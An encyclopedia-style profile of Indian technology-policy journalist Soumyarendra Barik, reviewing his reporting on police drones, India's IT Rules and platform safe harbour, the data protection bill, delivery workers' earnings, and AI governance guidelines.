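# Soumyarendra Barik: a technology policy reporter's career and work

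## Career and the policy field he covers

Soumyarendra Barik is an Indian journalist who reports on technology policy for The Indian Express, a national English-language daily. He covers the Indian government's rules for social media companies, telecom operators and developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and also writes about people who work for delivery apps. He previously reported for Entrackr, a business news site. Before that, he probably wrote for MediaNama, a specialist publication on digital policy, though the evidence for this is good but incomplete.

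### Drones at MediaNama, 2020

The evidence that Barik wrote for MediaNama comes from footnotes in *Virus Detected* (Vijayakumar and Ranjit, 2021), a study of the technologies India used against Covid-19. The footnotes cite seven MediaNama stories about drones by "Barik, S.", published between 14 February and 26 October 2020. They give only a surname and an initial, but this is probably the same reporter, because his first known story for Entrackr, in March 2021, was also about Indian drone regulation. It is less clear whether he was on MediaNama's staff.

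MediaNama writes for people who follow Indian digital policy closely, and it sells subscriptions. The government launched Aarogya Setu, the national contact-tracing app, in April 2020, and within four weeks MediaNama (2020) had interviewed the official who led the project and the lawyer who drafted the app's privacy policy. Its late-2021 headlines about the state of Telangana, on facial recognition at ration shops, voting by smartphone and drones that carry medicines, are typical of its ordinary coverage.

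Several of the drone stories came from requests under the Right to Information Act, which lets any citizen ask a public authority for its records. In February 2020 Barik reported that one division of the Delhi Police, in reply to one request, denied using drones to film protesters against the Citizenship Amendment Act, a 2019 law that eased citizenship for non-Muslim migrants from three neighbouring countries. About six weeks later he reported on another reply, which said the Delhi Police had "hired" drones to record the city's assembly elections and the riots of that winter. Vijayakumar and Ranjit call the replies inconsistent. They do not strictly contradict each other, since the denial came from one division and concerned different events, but together they gave the public no clear account of when and why the force flew drones.

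Then came the lockdown, and police forces across the country took to drones to enforce it. Barik followed them from city to city:

- In Kasargod, a district of Kerala, officers said that drone footage had helped them arrest 160 to 170 people in three days. They kept the footage on their own phones and asked the private operators to delete theirs.
- In Mumbai the police worked with an industry body, the Drone Federation of India, and with private companies. An authorisation letter limited the flights to set areas and a height of 100 metres, and required a uniformed officer to be present.
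- In Amritsar the drones carried software that estimated the distance between two people and sent the police the coordinates of anyone standing too close.

Vijayakumar and Ranjit relied on this reporting in their chapter on drones and privacy. The Mumbai letter is not public, and they knew its terms because MediaNama had quoted part of it. They found few official documents on how the police and the private operators divided the work, and Barik's stories are the main record for long stretches of the chapter. Smit Shah, the federation's director, gave them a different view of the Mumbai flights. He said that the aim was to watch crowds, not individuals, that the cameras flew too high to see into anyone's window, and that some people had blown the matter out of proportion. That may well be true of Mumbai, but in Kasargod the police used the footage to make arrests.

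His July 2020 story covered the permissions for government drone use during the pandemic. In May the Ministry of Civil Aviation had conditionally exempted government bodies from the usual drone rules for Covid-19 work and opened an online portal, GARUD, to speed up the exemptions. A Right to Information reply showed that the portal had granted none by 25 June. Amber Dubey, a joint secretary at the ministry, explained that many agencies felt more comfortable sending letters and emails. Exemptions were therefore probably granted outside the portal, as Vijayakumar and Ranjit conclude.

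### Entrackr, 2021

Entrackr covers India's start-ups and the companies around them, mainly for business readers. The site prints Barik's full name, which is clear evidence that he wrote for it. Its policy archive has thirteen of his stories between 18 March and 22 June 2021, and eighteen more between 7 September and 25 November.

Barik's March story for Entrackr continued his MediaNama work. The civil aviation ministry had just issued India's first dedicated drone rules, and Barik found that they offered little to people on the ground. The word "privacy" appeared once. Operators had to ensure privacy while flying, but the rules did not explain how, and they gave people whose privacy was violated no way to claim damages. The tests for certifying drones did not check privacy either. Entrackr credited the ministry with making pilots protect the data they collect and keep it from third parties,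 but described the "biggest problem" as a clause that let the government exempt its own agencies in the "national interest". On 27 April, less than six weeks after the story appeared, the ministry used this power to exempt the police forces of every state and all bodies under the Ministry of Home Affairs, again with conditions, as Vijayakumar and Ranjit record.

After March he mostly stopped writing about drones. Ten of the thirteen stories from the first part of this period concern WhatsApp, Twitter or Facebook, and most of those ten are about the government's new social media rules. In the autumn he also covered app-store commissions, cryptocurrency, facial recognition and subsidies for vehicle makers, and in November he wrote several stories on the data protection bill then before a parliamentary committee. He continued to file information requests, and used one in an October story to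 show that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had no system for telling people about data breaches.

Between the two stretches, in August, he spent a day following a food delivery worker around Gurgaon, near Delhi, for an Entrackr story. On his own blog, Tech Line, he published the material cut from the story for length, and LiveWire, a sister site of the news outlet The Wire, republished the post. LiveWire's *What I Learnt From Tailing a Zomato Delivery Worker For a Day* gives the fullest description of his interests from this period: technology, policy and society, particularly labour. Readers had asked about tips, and Barik admitted in the post that the original story should have covered them.

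### The Indian Express

It is uncertain which month Barik moved to The Indian Express. His last known Entrackr byline is from 25 November 2021. The next policy story in Entrackr's archive, from 25 January 2022, is by Aroon Deep, who had been writing for MediaNama in September 2021. This is consistent with Barik leaving around the turn of the year, but a two-month gap in one archive is weak evidence.

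Barik's move to The Indian Express brought him readers who may know less about platform rules than MediaNama's subscribers and Entrackr's business readers. *Sunil Abraham and The Indian Express*, an archive page that collects one internet policy expert's writing for the paper and his appearances in it, describes the Express as known for its interest in constitutional values and public accountability, and for its reporting on technology and state power. Barik covers AI, data protection and telecom there, and in 2026 he returned to reporting on delivery workers. The New Indian Express, despite its name, is a separate newspaper with its own staff.

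### The law behind the beat

Several government bodies make technology policy in India. The Ministry of Civil Aviation regulates drones, the Department of Telecommunications oversees telecom networks, and the Competition Commission of India handles complaints about Google's market power. But most rules for online platforms and AI come from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), and most of Barik's reporting involves the ministry.

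MeitY's main statute is the Information Technology Act, 2000, or IT Act. It regulates platforms as *intermediaries*, a category that covers anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of someone else, or provides a service with respect to that record. The India Forum (2026), an online journal of essays on public affairs, lists social media, messaging, video-sharing and search services as intermediaries, along with internet and cloud providers. Whether a company counts as an intermediary depends on the record in question, so a newspaper's website can be one for readers' comments but not for its own articles.

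The status matters because Section 79 of the Act gives intermediaries *safe harbour*. If a user uploads a video that defames a shopkeeper, the shopkeeper can sue the user, but Section 79 shields the platform from liability if it meets certain conditions. Broadly, the platform must not have started the transmission, chosen the audience or altered the content. It must remove unlawful material when a court or the government tells it to. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a private complaint alone does not trigger this duty. The platform must also observe "due diligence", which the Act largely leaves the government to define.

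The government issued the IT Rules in February 2021 and has amended them several times since. Every intermediary must publish its terms of use and deal with users' complaints. Social media companies with more than five million registered users in India must also appoint a chief compliance officer, a contact person for the police and a grievance officer, all of whom must live in India. Large messaging services must be able to identify the first sender of a message if a court or an authorised official orders it. Another part of the Rules covers digital news publishers, so Barik has been reporting on regulations that also apply to the sites he writes for.

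An intermediary that breaks the Rules loses safe harbour, but the shopkeeper still has to prove that the video defamed him and that the platform is legally responsible for it. A court decides in each case whether the protection applies. An official's announcement that a platform has lost safe harbour may frighten the company, but it does not settle the legal question.

The arrangement gives MeitY considerable power because it can change the conditions of immunity by amending the Rules, without asking Parliament for a new Act. PRS Legislative Research's *Amendments to IT Rules, 2021* describes how it did so in 2022. Platforms previously had to do little more than tell users what content was prohibited, but now they had to make reasonable efforts to stop users from posting it. The amendments also provided for committees to hear appeals from users who disagreed with a platform's grievance officer,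 for example over a wrongly removed post, but the central government sets up these committees.

A 2023 amendment went further, requiring platforms to make efforts to keep users from spreading information about the central government that a government-chosen fact-check unit had identified as false or misleading. SabrangIndia, a news site focused on civil rights, pointed out that a platform that ignored the unit risked losing its safe harbour. The rule made it legally risky to leave a flagged post up, though it did not order its removal, and a company with millions of posts and little stake in any one of them would often remove it. The comedian Kunal Kamra challenged the amendment in April 2023, and the Bombay High Court struck it down in September 2024.

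The India Forum makes a broader version of this complaint about the 2026 changes, which followed new rules on AI-made content and much shorter deadlines for removing posts. It argues that the government presents such amendments as clarification and housekeeping, while in practice they shift authority over what people can publish. Not every amendment fits that description, and the appeal committees of 2022 are at least a mixed case. Still, the complaint helps explain why a reporter on this beat spends so much time on drafts, notices and the wording of sub-rules.

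While Barik was covering the IT Act, India was also developing new laws on data protection and telecommunications. The Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, but when he was writing about police drones, India still had no general data protection law, and the bill that the government had introduced in 2019 was still with a parliamentary committee. In 2022 the government published new drafts of a data protection law and a telecommunications law. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, judged that together they would overhaul the legal framework for the internet in India. Parliament passed both in 2023.

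## Social media rules and the data protection bill, 2021

In his policy stories for Entrackr, Barik followed two pieces of law as they took shape. In May and June 2021 he reported on how WhatsApp, Twitter and Facebook responded to the new IT Rules. In November he obtained details of a parliamentary committee's confidential draft report on the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019. Much of this work can be checked against court filings, a ministry's answer to Parliament and accounts of the committee's final report. Those sources support most of the facts he reported, but some of his legal conclusions went too far.

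### WhatsApp and the first sender

The duties for large platforms took effect on 26 May 2021. The day before, WhatsApp had asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the duty that affected it most, usually called *traceability*, which required it to identify the first sender of a message when officials demanded it. Barik's Entrackr story of 26 May used a statement and a blog post from WhatsApp and comments from a lawyer, Divij Joshi. The IT ministry had not answered Barik's questions when the story appeared.

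WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Suppose a rumour passes through a hundred chats and the police want to know who sent it first. WhatsApp would have to recognise the same message in all those chats without reading it. Nobody can know in advance which rumour a court will ask about, so the company would need a record of every message. WhatsApp compared this to keeping a fingerprint of each message, and argued that it would violate the right to privacy that the Supreme Court had recognised in 2017. It also doubted that the records would identify the culprit. People often paste text from elsewhere on the internet into a chat, so the first sender on WhatsApp may not be the author.

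Barik covered the technical dispute in an Entrackr explainer on 8 June. Steven Bellovin, a cryptographer at Columbia University, told him that metadata can show who talked to whom, but that tracing the content of encrypted messages is impossible. But V. Kamakoti, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, had proposed in a 2019 Madras High Court case that WhatsApp tag each message with information about its originator. Another IIT professor, Manoj Prabhakaran, replied that impersonation would be hard to prevent. Anyone who could forge a tag could make an innocent person look like the author.

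Brijesh Singh, an inspector general in the Maharashtra police, made the case for the government. He said a record that two suspects were in contact proves little unless investigators know what they shared. Tarunima Prabhakar, whose organisation Tattle works on misinformation on WhatsApp, pointed out that the police can already seize a suspect's phone and read the messages on it. Singh asked how many phones he would have to seize after a mob lynching. He had a point, since one phone shows who forwarded a message to its owner but not where the message began. But Katitza Rodriguez of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objected that WhatsApp would have to keep records on everyone to identify a few, and Singh's example does not answer that objection.

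The explainer is fair to the government in noting that the Rules did not order companies to break encryption but left them to find a method of tracing messages, a point critics often blurred. The real disagreement was over whether any acceptable method exists, and it continued for years. In a later ThePrint article, Rizvi of the think tank The Dialogue still maintained that traceability was impossible without breaking encryption.

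The lawsuit moved slowly. JURIST's *India high court issues notice to government in WhatsApp challenge* (2021), a legal news report from August, confirms that WhatsApp petitioned the court in May. Three months later, the judges had only asked the government for a reply.

### Twitter and the loss of safe harbour

Twitter's dispute with the government was about the staff it had to appoint under the 2021 Rules. Platforms had needed a grievance officer since 2011, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*. The 2021 Rules required large platforms to give the job to an employee and to fill two other India-based posts, for compliance and police contact. Firstpost (2021) reported that a grievance officer had 24 hours to register a complaint and 15 days to resolve it. The residence requirement also gave the authorities someone in India to act against. Digital Planet (2023),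 a research programme at Tufts University, points out that the local officers of foreign platforms may be personally liable.

On 5 June the ministry sent Twitter what Barik's Entrackr headline called "one last notice". According to Money9 (2021), the ministry complained that Twitter had given no details of a compliance officer, that its grievance officer and police contact were not employees, and that its office address belonged to a law firm.

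Eleven days later Barik reported in Entrackr, citing two unnamed senior government officials, that Twitter had lost its safe harbour, the immunity for users' posts. Twitter neither confirmed nor denied this, but said it had retained an interim compliance officer. The two officials were weak as independent sources, because the government was spreading the same message widely. The News Minute reported that government sources had circulated a statement to the media that day.

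The factual part of the story was right. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told Parliament in a written answer on 29 July that Twitter had failed to appoint any of the three officers by 26 May (*Removal of Safe Harbour Immunity to Twitter*, 2021). But Barik was wrong to write that platforms which break the Rules "lose their intermediary status". Under the ministry's reading, they lose only their exemption from liability. As The Wire explained at the time, the IT Act defines an intermediary by the service it provides, so Twitter remained one whether or not it appointed the officers.

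In July, members of Parliament asked what criteria the ministry had used to decide that Twitter had lost its exemption, and what procedure would settle the company's liability. The ministry's answer describes no evaluation or procedure. It cites rule 7, under which a company that does not comply loses the exemption, and adds that the ministry keeps no register of intermediaries, so there was no licence for an official to cancel. The government treats the loss as automatic, and repeated in an answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, that companies breaking the Rules end up "automatically losing" their exemption.

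But it was for the courts to decide whether Twitter still had the exemption. Barik's story mentions a possible first test, a case in which Uttar Pradesh state police had named Twitter over a viral video of an assault on an elderly Muslim man. Joshi told Barik that the question arises separately for each message. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, likewise said that the courts, not the government, would decide. The ministry partly conceded the point on 28 June. The Quint's *Twitter Loses Legal Protection Over Non-Compliance*, which draws on an Indian Express report, quotes the ministry as saying that Twitter had lost its protection but that it was "up to the courts to decide finally".

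The 16 June story is best read as an accurate account of what the government believed. Barik stated as fact that Twitter "can now be held liable" for users' posts, and included the lawyers' objections only later in the story.

JURIST's *India government* (2021) records that the government set out its position in an affidavit to the Delhi High Court in early July. This was one side's sworn statement, so it did not settle the matter either. Barik covered the filing on 5 July, and on 24 September he reported that the government had told the same court that Twitter had now appointed key officials. Only the headlines of these two Entrackr stories survive.

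### Facebook's and WhatsApp's grievance officers

While the ministry was pressing Twitter, Barik checked whether other companies met the same requirements. Only the headline of his 17 June story on Facebook and a summary he gave the next day survive. Facebook's website listed a law firm's address for its grievance officer, Spoorthi Priya, and the company would not confirm that Priya was an employee. Instagram, which Facebook owned, gave the same name and address. Facebook was therefore doing one of the things for which the ministry had just reprimanded Twitter, though this does not prove that Priya worked for the law firm.

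He had a firmer case against WhatsApp. On 18 June at least three unnamed people told Entrackr that WhatsApp's grievance officer, Paresh B. Lal, was a senior associate at AZB & Partners, a law firm whose clients included WhatsApp. One of them said the appointment was temporary. WhatsApp declined to comment, and neither Lal nor the firm replied. Barik also used WhatsApp's website, which listed a post box in Hyderabad as the company's Indian address until at least the night of 16 June. On 17 June this changed to the Delhi address of Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, the law firm Facebook was using.

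IBTimes India credited Entrackr with the discovery. Business Insider India later reported that Lal had left both WhatsApp and AZB & Partners to practise on his own, and that another AZB partner had temporarily taken over his role at WhatsApp. That report also relies on unnamed sources, but it supports what Barik wrote about Lal's employer. It also means WhatsApp replaced one outside lawyer with another.

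The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had objected when Twitter appointed an outside lawyer as its interim grievance officer. Barik asked whether it had any concerns about WhatsApp doing the same, and got no reply. Six weeks later, in the answer about Twitter, the ministry told Parliament that Facebook, WhatsApp and other large platforms had informed it that they were complying or were committed to complying. It added that it would learn of any breach when a user reported one.

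This looks like uneven enforcement, though the cases differed. Business Insider India mentions reports, based on government sources, that WhatsApp had appointed a chief compliance officer in May. Twitter had none of the three officers at that point.

### The committee's draft report

The joint committee of both houses had been examining the bill for nearly two years when Barik published three exclusives on its draft report, on 12 and 13 November 2021. All three rely on unnamed people who knew the draft's contents. For two of them, someone read parts of the draft aloud to Entrackr, so Barik could quote its wording as well as a source's account. He warned in each that the text was not final. The committee presented its report to Parliament on 16 December, according to the *Referencer on the Recommendations of the Joint Parliamentary Committee Report* by Goyal, Somayajula and colleagues (2022),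 so readers could soon compare it with the draft he had described.

The story on data localisation, the policy of keeping Indians' data in India, proved the most accurate. The bill already required companies to keep a copy in India of any sensitive data they sent abroad, such as health or financial records. Barik reported in Entrackr that the committee also wanted foreign companies to copy data they already held to India "in a time-bound manner". Onmanorama (2021) quotes the same phrase from the final report, in a passage that covers both sensitive and "critical" personal data. The bill never defined critical data, as Barik pointed out, so a foreign company could not know how much it would have to copy until the government told it.

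He gave both sides of the argument over localisation. The government said that storing data in India would give people more control over how companies used it. BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, expected higher costs. Privacy advocates feared that the police could get data more easily if it was stored in the country. To ease the burden on small Indian firms, the draft called for a gradual transition and suggested using revenue from localisation to help them comply.

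On 12 November, Barik reported in an Entrackr exclusive that the committee wanted to regulate social media companies as publishers, which are responsible for what they print. NDTV's *Parliament Panel Wants A Regulator For Facebook, Twitter* (2021), a Bloomberg story from 24 November, reported the same plan. According to The Wire, the final report called for treating platforms as publishers, as Barik had reported.

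Barik described the proposal as in effect an end to platforms' immunity, but the sentence he quoted from the draft is narrower. It would require a platform to verify any user who applied with the right documents, and make the platform responsible for posts from unverified accounts. A platform could therefore limit its liability by verifying more people, though Barik doubted that any company could verify all its users. He also wondered why a committee on data protection was dealing with the matter. Raman Jit Singh Chima of Access Now, an international digital rights group, later called the proposal a first for any data protection law.

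### Exemptions for the government

The remaining exclusive, also from 12 November, was the least reliable. Clause 35 of the bill let the central government exempt any of its agencies from all or part of the law. A person familiar with the draft told Entrackr that the committee wanted to allow this only in "exceptional" cases and through a "just, fair, reasonable and proportionate procedure". PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary* uses the same four adjectives but does not mention a restriction to exceptional cases.

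The source had the wording right, but the change was modest. The government would have to follow a fairer procedure but would still choose which agencies to exempt. The Wire concluded that the committee had not recommended any major dilution of the clause. Barik's headline, which said the committee had approved "limiting exemptions", led readers to expect a bigger change. He also wrote that the existing clause had no checks and balances, but the bill required each exemption order to set out safeguards and oversight, although the government would write those orders itself.

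In the same story, Barik reported that non-personal data, meaning data that does not identify anyone, would stay outside the law, but the committee's final report recommended including it. Either the story was wrong about this second recommendation or the committee changed its mind. According to PRS Legislative Research, the committee thought personal and non-personal data could not be clearly separated, and it proposed dropping "Personal" from the law's title.

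Barik wrote about the subject again on 25 November in an Entrackr piece headlined "'National security' bogey overrides objections to issue of access to personal data". The word "bogey" suggests that the piece was more analysis than news, but only the headline survives.

His March analysis in Entrackr of the drone rules criticised a similar power to exempt government agencies. He relied mainly on the text of the rules and an interview with a lawyer, Saumya Jaju. He noted that the rules did not require operators to seek people's consent before flying a drone over them, and that European operators, unlike Indian ones, had to assess the effect on data protection before a flight. The government replaced those rules within the year. According to The Quint, the new version does not mention privacy.

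The government withdrew the data protection bill in August 2022, as Verma (2022) recounts in *India's Latest Draft Bill on Data Protection*. It published a new draft later that year, which led to the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. *Government Access to Data under the DPDP Act, 2023*, an analysis by the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, describes the Act's exemptions for the government as broad.

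## Delivery work reported from the road, 2021 and 2026

Barik has twice reported on delivery work from the road. In August 2021, he followed a rider for Zomato, a food delivery app, through a Sunday in Gurgaon for Entrackr. In or around January 2026, he did delivery work himself for three days in Delhi, reporting for The Indian Express. The Entrackr story gives enough detail to calculate the rider's hourly earnings. Accounts of the Express report give less detail, and the only hourly figure linked to it, Rs 34, may not be Barik's.

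### Sumit Kumar's Sunday

Sumit Kumar, 31, was sheltering from heavy rain under a shop roof in Gurgaon's Sector 31 market when Barik approached him. He hesitated, then agreed to let Barik follow him on a Honda Activa scooter. Barik wrote in a follow-up essay on LiveWire that they met on a Sunday in early August. The year was 2021, since Entrackr described Zomato as recently listed on the stock market and the company listed that July.

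Kumar had ridden for Zomato for over four years, while the company estimated that its average rider stayed about one, so he could remember better terms than most of his colleagues had ever had. The base pay, a fixed sum for each completed order, had fallen from a high of Rs 40 to between Rs 20 and Rs 25. He told Barik that nobody could afford even underwear on that alone.

Riders made up the difference with incentives. Zomato paid Kumar an extra Rs 200 if he completed 12 orders in a day, and up to Rs 800 if he completed 22. To collect the Rs 200, he had to stay logged in from 7 pm to 11.59 pm and cancel no orders. Kumar took about ten hours to complete 12 orders that Sunday. At the same pace, 22 would have taken him more than 18 hours.

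He gave up a surge payment of Rs 30 an order to spend a couple of hours at home with his two sons while it rained. He did not feel like going back to work after that, but he was on the road again by about 4 pm to meet the target, and he delivered the twelfth order at 11.20 pm. He told Barik the Rs 200 would buy a week's vegetables. On a video call that night, he told his wife it would go towards the electricity and rubbish bills.

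Noopur Raval, a researcher at the AI Now Institute in New York, told Barik that base pay creates an illusion of guaranteed income, and that riders find out only later that the incentives work like sales targets. That may be true of new riders, but Kumar understood the targets and rode for them anyway because his family had no other income.

Zomato had also sold Kumar a plastic delivery box for Rs 4,000. It was refunding Rs 400 for each week in which he worked at least 20 hours between 7 pm and midnight, the equivalent of four full evenings. Kumar had bought the box in February and recovered Rs 3,200 by August. Barik wrote that Kumar had followed the rule diligently, but did not explain why eight qualifying weeks had taken about half a year. Kumar believed that Zomato's algorithm favoured riders with the box, since his wait between orders had dropped from 10 to 15 minutes to two or three.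 Entrackr said it could not verify this.

Barik withheld Kumar's exact place in Zomato's weekly ranking of riders, and the area it covered, to protect his identity. This was an odd precaution, because the story gave his name, age and years of service, and the follow-up essay named the market where the two men met.

### What the day paid

Kumar earned Rs 587.30 for the deliveries and Rs 200 for reaching the target, a total of Rs 787.30, or a little under $11 at the time. He rode 107 kilometres. The table below uses a ten-hour shift, though his ran slightly longer. Its fuel cost of Rs 214 is based on a motorcycle that travels 50 kilometres per litre and petrol at Rs 100 a litre, roughly the local price that month.

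| | Day's total (Rs) | Per hour (Rs) | Per order (Rs) | Per km (Rs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With incentive | 787 | 79 | 66 | 7.4 |
| Without incentive | 587 | 59 | 49 | 5.5 |
| With incentive, after fuel | 573 | 57 | 48 | 5.4 |
| Without incentive, after fuel | 373 | 37 | 31 | 3.5 |

If the motorcycle got only 40 kilometres to the litre, Kumar's hourly pay after fuel was Rs 52 rather than Rs 57. At either mileage, missing the target by one order would have cost him more than a third of his pay after fuel.

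Zomato told Entrackr that it factored fuel costs into its payments every month. If it meant that it paid a separate sum for fuel, the after-fuel figures are too low. If it meant only that its rates allowed for fuel, the figures don't need changing, though they still leave out the costs of servicing and phone data.

The base pay and incentives Barik described do not account for all the money Kumar earned from Zomato. Twelve orders at Rs 25 come to Rs 300, and Kumar earned nearly twice that before the incentive. The company said it also paid for distance and waiting time, which probably explains most of the gap. The base rate of Rs 20 to 25 per order therefore understates his earnings, though the longer trips also used more of his petrol.

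The Sunday was probably a poor day for him. According to Entrackr, the Rs 4,000 box cost a sixth of his monthly earnings, so he normally made about Rs 24,000 a month, or roughly Rs 920 a day over a six-day week. After petrol, maintenance and rent, he had Rs 11,000 to 12,000 left. In his best month, in 2018, he had made Rs 36,000.

Zomato said it paid its riders fairly. It reported in its financial disclosures that average pay had risen 20% over the past year, but Kumar said his own earnings had fallen by 10 to 15% in two years. Both can be true, since the periods differ and Zomato's figure is an average across a fleet of 310,000.

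### A cancelled order and no tips

The story "blew up", as Barik put it in the follow-up essay, and readers asked about tips. None of the 12 customers had tipped, which Kumar said was normal, since only about one customer in 15 or 20 did. Kumar also said he received tips made through the app in full. Barik attributed this claim to Kumar because he had seen no tip that would let him check it.

Barik wanted more people to tip, but he did not want tipping to become entirely normal, because Zomato could then "evade its responsibility" to pay its riders fairly. He called the question complex and said others were better qualified to answer it. The sums support his worry. If each customer that Sunday had added Rs 20, Kumar would have made an extra Rs 240, more than the incentive he rode until 11.20 pm to collect. With tips on that scale, Zomato could have dropped the incentive and left him no worse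 off. But Zomato had already cut base pay when hardly anyone tipped, so withholding tips does not protect riders' wages either.

The essay also describes a cancelled order. Kumar had picked up the food and then stopped at a security post because the rain was too heavy to ride in. The customer called repeatedly, told him to put on a raincoat, and cancelled just as Kumar set off again. Zomato would let him keep the food, but Kumar was bothered by the way the man had spoken to him, and he told Barik that there was sometimes no dignity in the job.

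By the end of the shift Barik's lower back hurt badly, and he asked how Kumar managed it every day. Kumar had had acute back pain for two years but had never seen a doctor because he feared the bill.

### Three days as a delivery partner

The evidence that Barik did the job himself comes from a column of 20 January by Kavitha Iyer, a senior editor at Article 14, a site that covers law and democracy. In *What The State And Start-Up Ecosystem's Celebration Of India's Gig Economy Tells*, Iyer (2026) praised his "finely reported account of three days he spent working as a delivery partner". Companies call riders "partners" and do not treat them as employees. Iyer listed the account among several recent pieces that ought to unsettle the industry's admirers, and added that some well-off readers on social media had dismissed them all as "Marxist".

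The figure of Rs 34 comes from TelecomLive's *Rs 34 an hour?*, a short item on a telecom news site. It is headlined as a "reality check" for Albinder Dhindsa, the chief executive of Blinkit, a quick-commerce app that delivers groceries within minutes from small local warehouses. The item describes three days of delivery work in Delhi by The Indian Express.

This is almost certainly the report that Iyer praised, and the Rs 34 figure may well come from it. But TelecomLive does not name Barik or say who calculated the figure or whether it allows for fuel. Iyer names him but gives no hourly rate. Neither lists the apps he worked for or his hours, orders, earnings and costs, so the calculation made for Kumar's Sunday cannot be repeated for Barik's three days.

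Rs 34 is at least a believable result for a bad stretch. At a meeting on New Year's Eve, riders showed Raghav Chadha, an opposition member of Parliament, app screens with Rs 200 to 250 for about six hours' work, as NDTV reported. That is Rs 33 to 42 an hour, though riders with a grievance had every reason to show him their worst days. Others earned more:

- A Blinkit rider from Uttarakhand made Rs 763 in 15 hours, or about Rs 51 an hour, according to Storyboard18's *Viral video shows Blinkit rider earning ₹763 after 15-hour shift* (2025).
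- Raju Kumar, a Zomato rider in Delhi, told the German broadcaster DW that he made Rs 700 to 900 in close to ten hours, which is Rs 70 to 90 an hour. Krishnan (2026), in *India's gig economy*, has his account.
- A Bengaluru reporter who tried the work made Rs 171 in an hour, before fuel, in Deccan Herald's *I hit the road as a food delivery agent*. A single seven-kilometre trip brought in Rs 75 of it.

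Raju Kumar's daily takings are close to the Rs 787 that Sumit Kumar made more than four years earlier, although prices had risen considerably by then. Two riders are too few to prove that pay did not rise.

Targets were still in use. Nikkei Asia's *For India's gig workers, Modi reforms skip rights protections* (2026) describes a Bengaluru rider, Sajjan Rai, waiting at nearly 11 pm for his 42nd order of the day. He averaged Rs 21 an order, and the 42nd would bring a bonus of Rs 550, so it was worth about as much to him as the previous 27 combined.

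### The companies' figures and the end of "10-minute" delivery

No company is on record as responding to Barik's Express report. The closest thing to a reply is a factsheet that Deepinder Goyal, chief executive of Eternal, which owns Zomato and Blinkit, posted on X. According to Restaurant India's *Zomato, Blinkit Earnings Data Sparks Fresh Debate on Gig Worker Rights*, the factsheet listed average earnings on Zomato as Rs 102 an hour in 2025, up from Rs 92 in 2024. The company based these averages on all the time riders were logged in, including waits between orders.

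Both figures could be accurate, even though Rs 102 is three times Rs 34. Goyal's figure is an average, before fuel costs, for everyone who delivers food for Zomato. The Rs 34 figure covers at most a few days of one newcomer's work, apparently on grocery apps, and possibly after costs. Over a month of 26 ten-hour days, the two rates come to about Rs 26,500 and Rs 8,800. An average also gives little information about the lowest-paid riders. The Patriot reported that the government's Economic Survey for 2025–26 found about 40% of gig workers earning less than Rs 15,000 a month, although some of them presumably work part-time. The Survey recommended minimum earnings per hour or per task, with pay for waiting time.

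The government acted on delivery work that January, but there is no good reason to credit Barik. Labour groups had struck on New Year's Eve, one of the busiest nights of the year. They demanded a minimum monthly income of Rs 24,000 to Rs 40,000, clear pay systems and an end to arbitrary account suspensions, as Krishnan reported. The government then pressed Blinkit and its rivals Zepto and Swiggy over their promise to deliver in ten minutes, citing rash riding and low pay for riders who missed the deadline, and the companies agreed to drop it. By 15 January Chadha was celebrating with riders, according to NDTV's *Delivery Gig*, and he too said he had spent a day doing the job.

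Iyer discusses the government's move and Barik's report without connecting them, and TelecomLive appears to place the report after the move. The strike is a much more likely cause of the move. Iyer doubted that the change would help riders much and called it "theatre, not transformation". The change did not affect what riders earn per order or the penalties they face.

### Following a rider and doing the job

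By following Kumar, Barik learned things that no app would have shown him. Kumar could compare four years of pay rates and explain what Rs 200 meant to his household. Barik also saw how Kumar reacted to the customer who cancelled. But Barik had to rely on Kumar's account of how the app worked, so he could not determine whether the Rs 4,000 box brought orders faster.

A reporter who signs up as a rider sees the offers, waits and deductions on his own phone. Iyer writes that riders lose Rs 30 each time they cannot accept an order, and a reporter on the job can check that by refusing one. But a beginner is slow, does not know the restaurants or the lanes, and may miss targets that an experienced rider would reach. The reporter also has a salary, so he can go home when it rains without worrying about lost earnings.

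In May 2026, The Wire's *Instant Delivery Companies Say They're Sheltering Workers From the Heat* partly avoided this problem. Its reporter registered with several delivery apps during a heatwave after speaking to scores of riders at stores across different companies, so he could compare his own experience with theirs.

Many of the costs of the work also take longer than a day or three to appear. Zomato deactivated Raju Kumar's account for a week, and he could not pay his rent. Vishal, a Nagpur rider in The India Forum's *Twenty Rupees, Twenty Minutes*, had paid Rs 2,000 in fines in a year for jumping signals when deadlines were tight. Even three full evenings from 7 pm to midnight would not qualify a rider for the repayments on Sumit Kumar's box, because they come to 15 hours and Zomato required 20.

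## AI, data protection and telecom at The Indian Express

Barik covers AI, data protection and telecom for The Indian Express and has presumably written many stories on them, but the available evidence does not tie him to any particular one. Two Express articles from late 2025, on the government's AI governance guidelines and on labels for AI-made content, fall within his beat. They are known mainly through summaries on exam-coaching sites, which leave out the author's name, so either could be his or a colleague's. Until someone checks the paper's own bylines, the articles are evidence only of how the Express covered AI policy.

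### The AI governance guidelines

MeitY published its AI governance guidelines in early November 2025, and the Express ran an explainer on them. Shankar IAS Parliament's *Governance Guidelines for AI* and Vision IAS's *What govt’s AI guidelines mean for tech regulation in India* (2025) both summarise the explainer. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, drafted the guidelines and saw no immediate need for a separate AI law. It wanted the government to apply existing laws, such as the IT Act and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, and amend them where they left gaps. A company's liability would depend on its role and on how risky its system was.

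The explainer said the guidelines "could serve as a blueprint" for regulation, and this cautious description has remained accurate. Nearly a year later, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still classed them as non-binding. One of the laws they relied on, the data protection Act, was not yet fully in operation. The government issued the Act's detailed rules on 13 November 2025, days after the guidelines, and is phasing them in until 2027.

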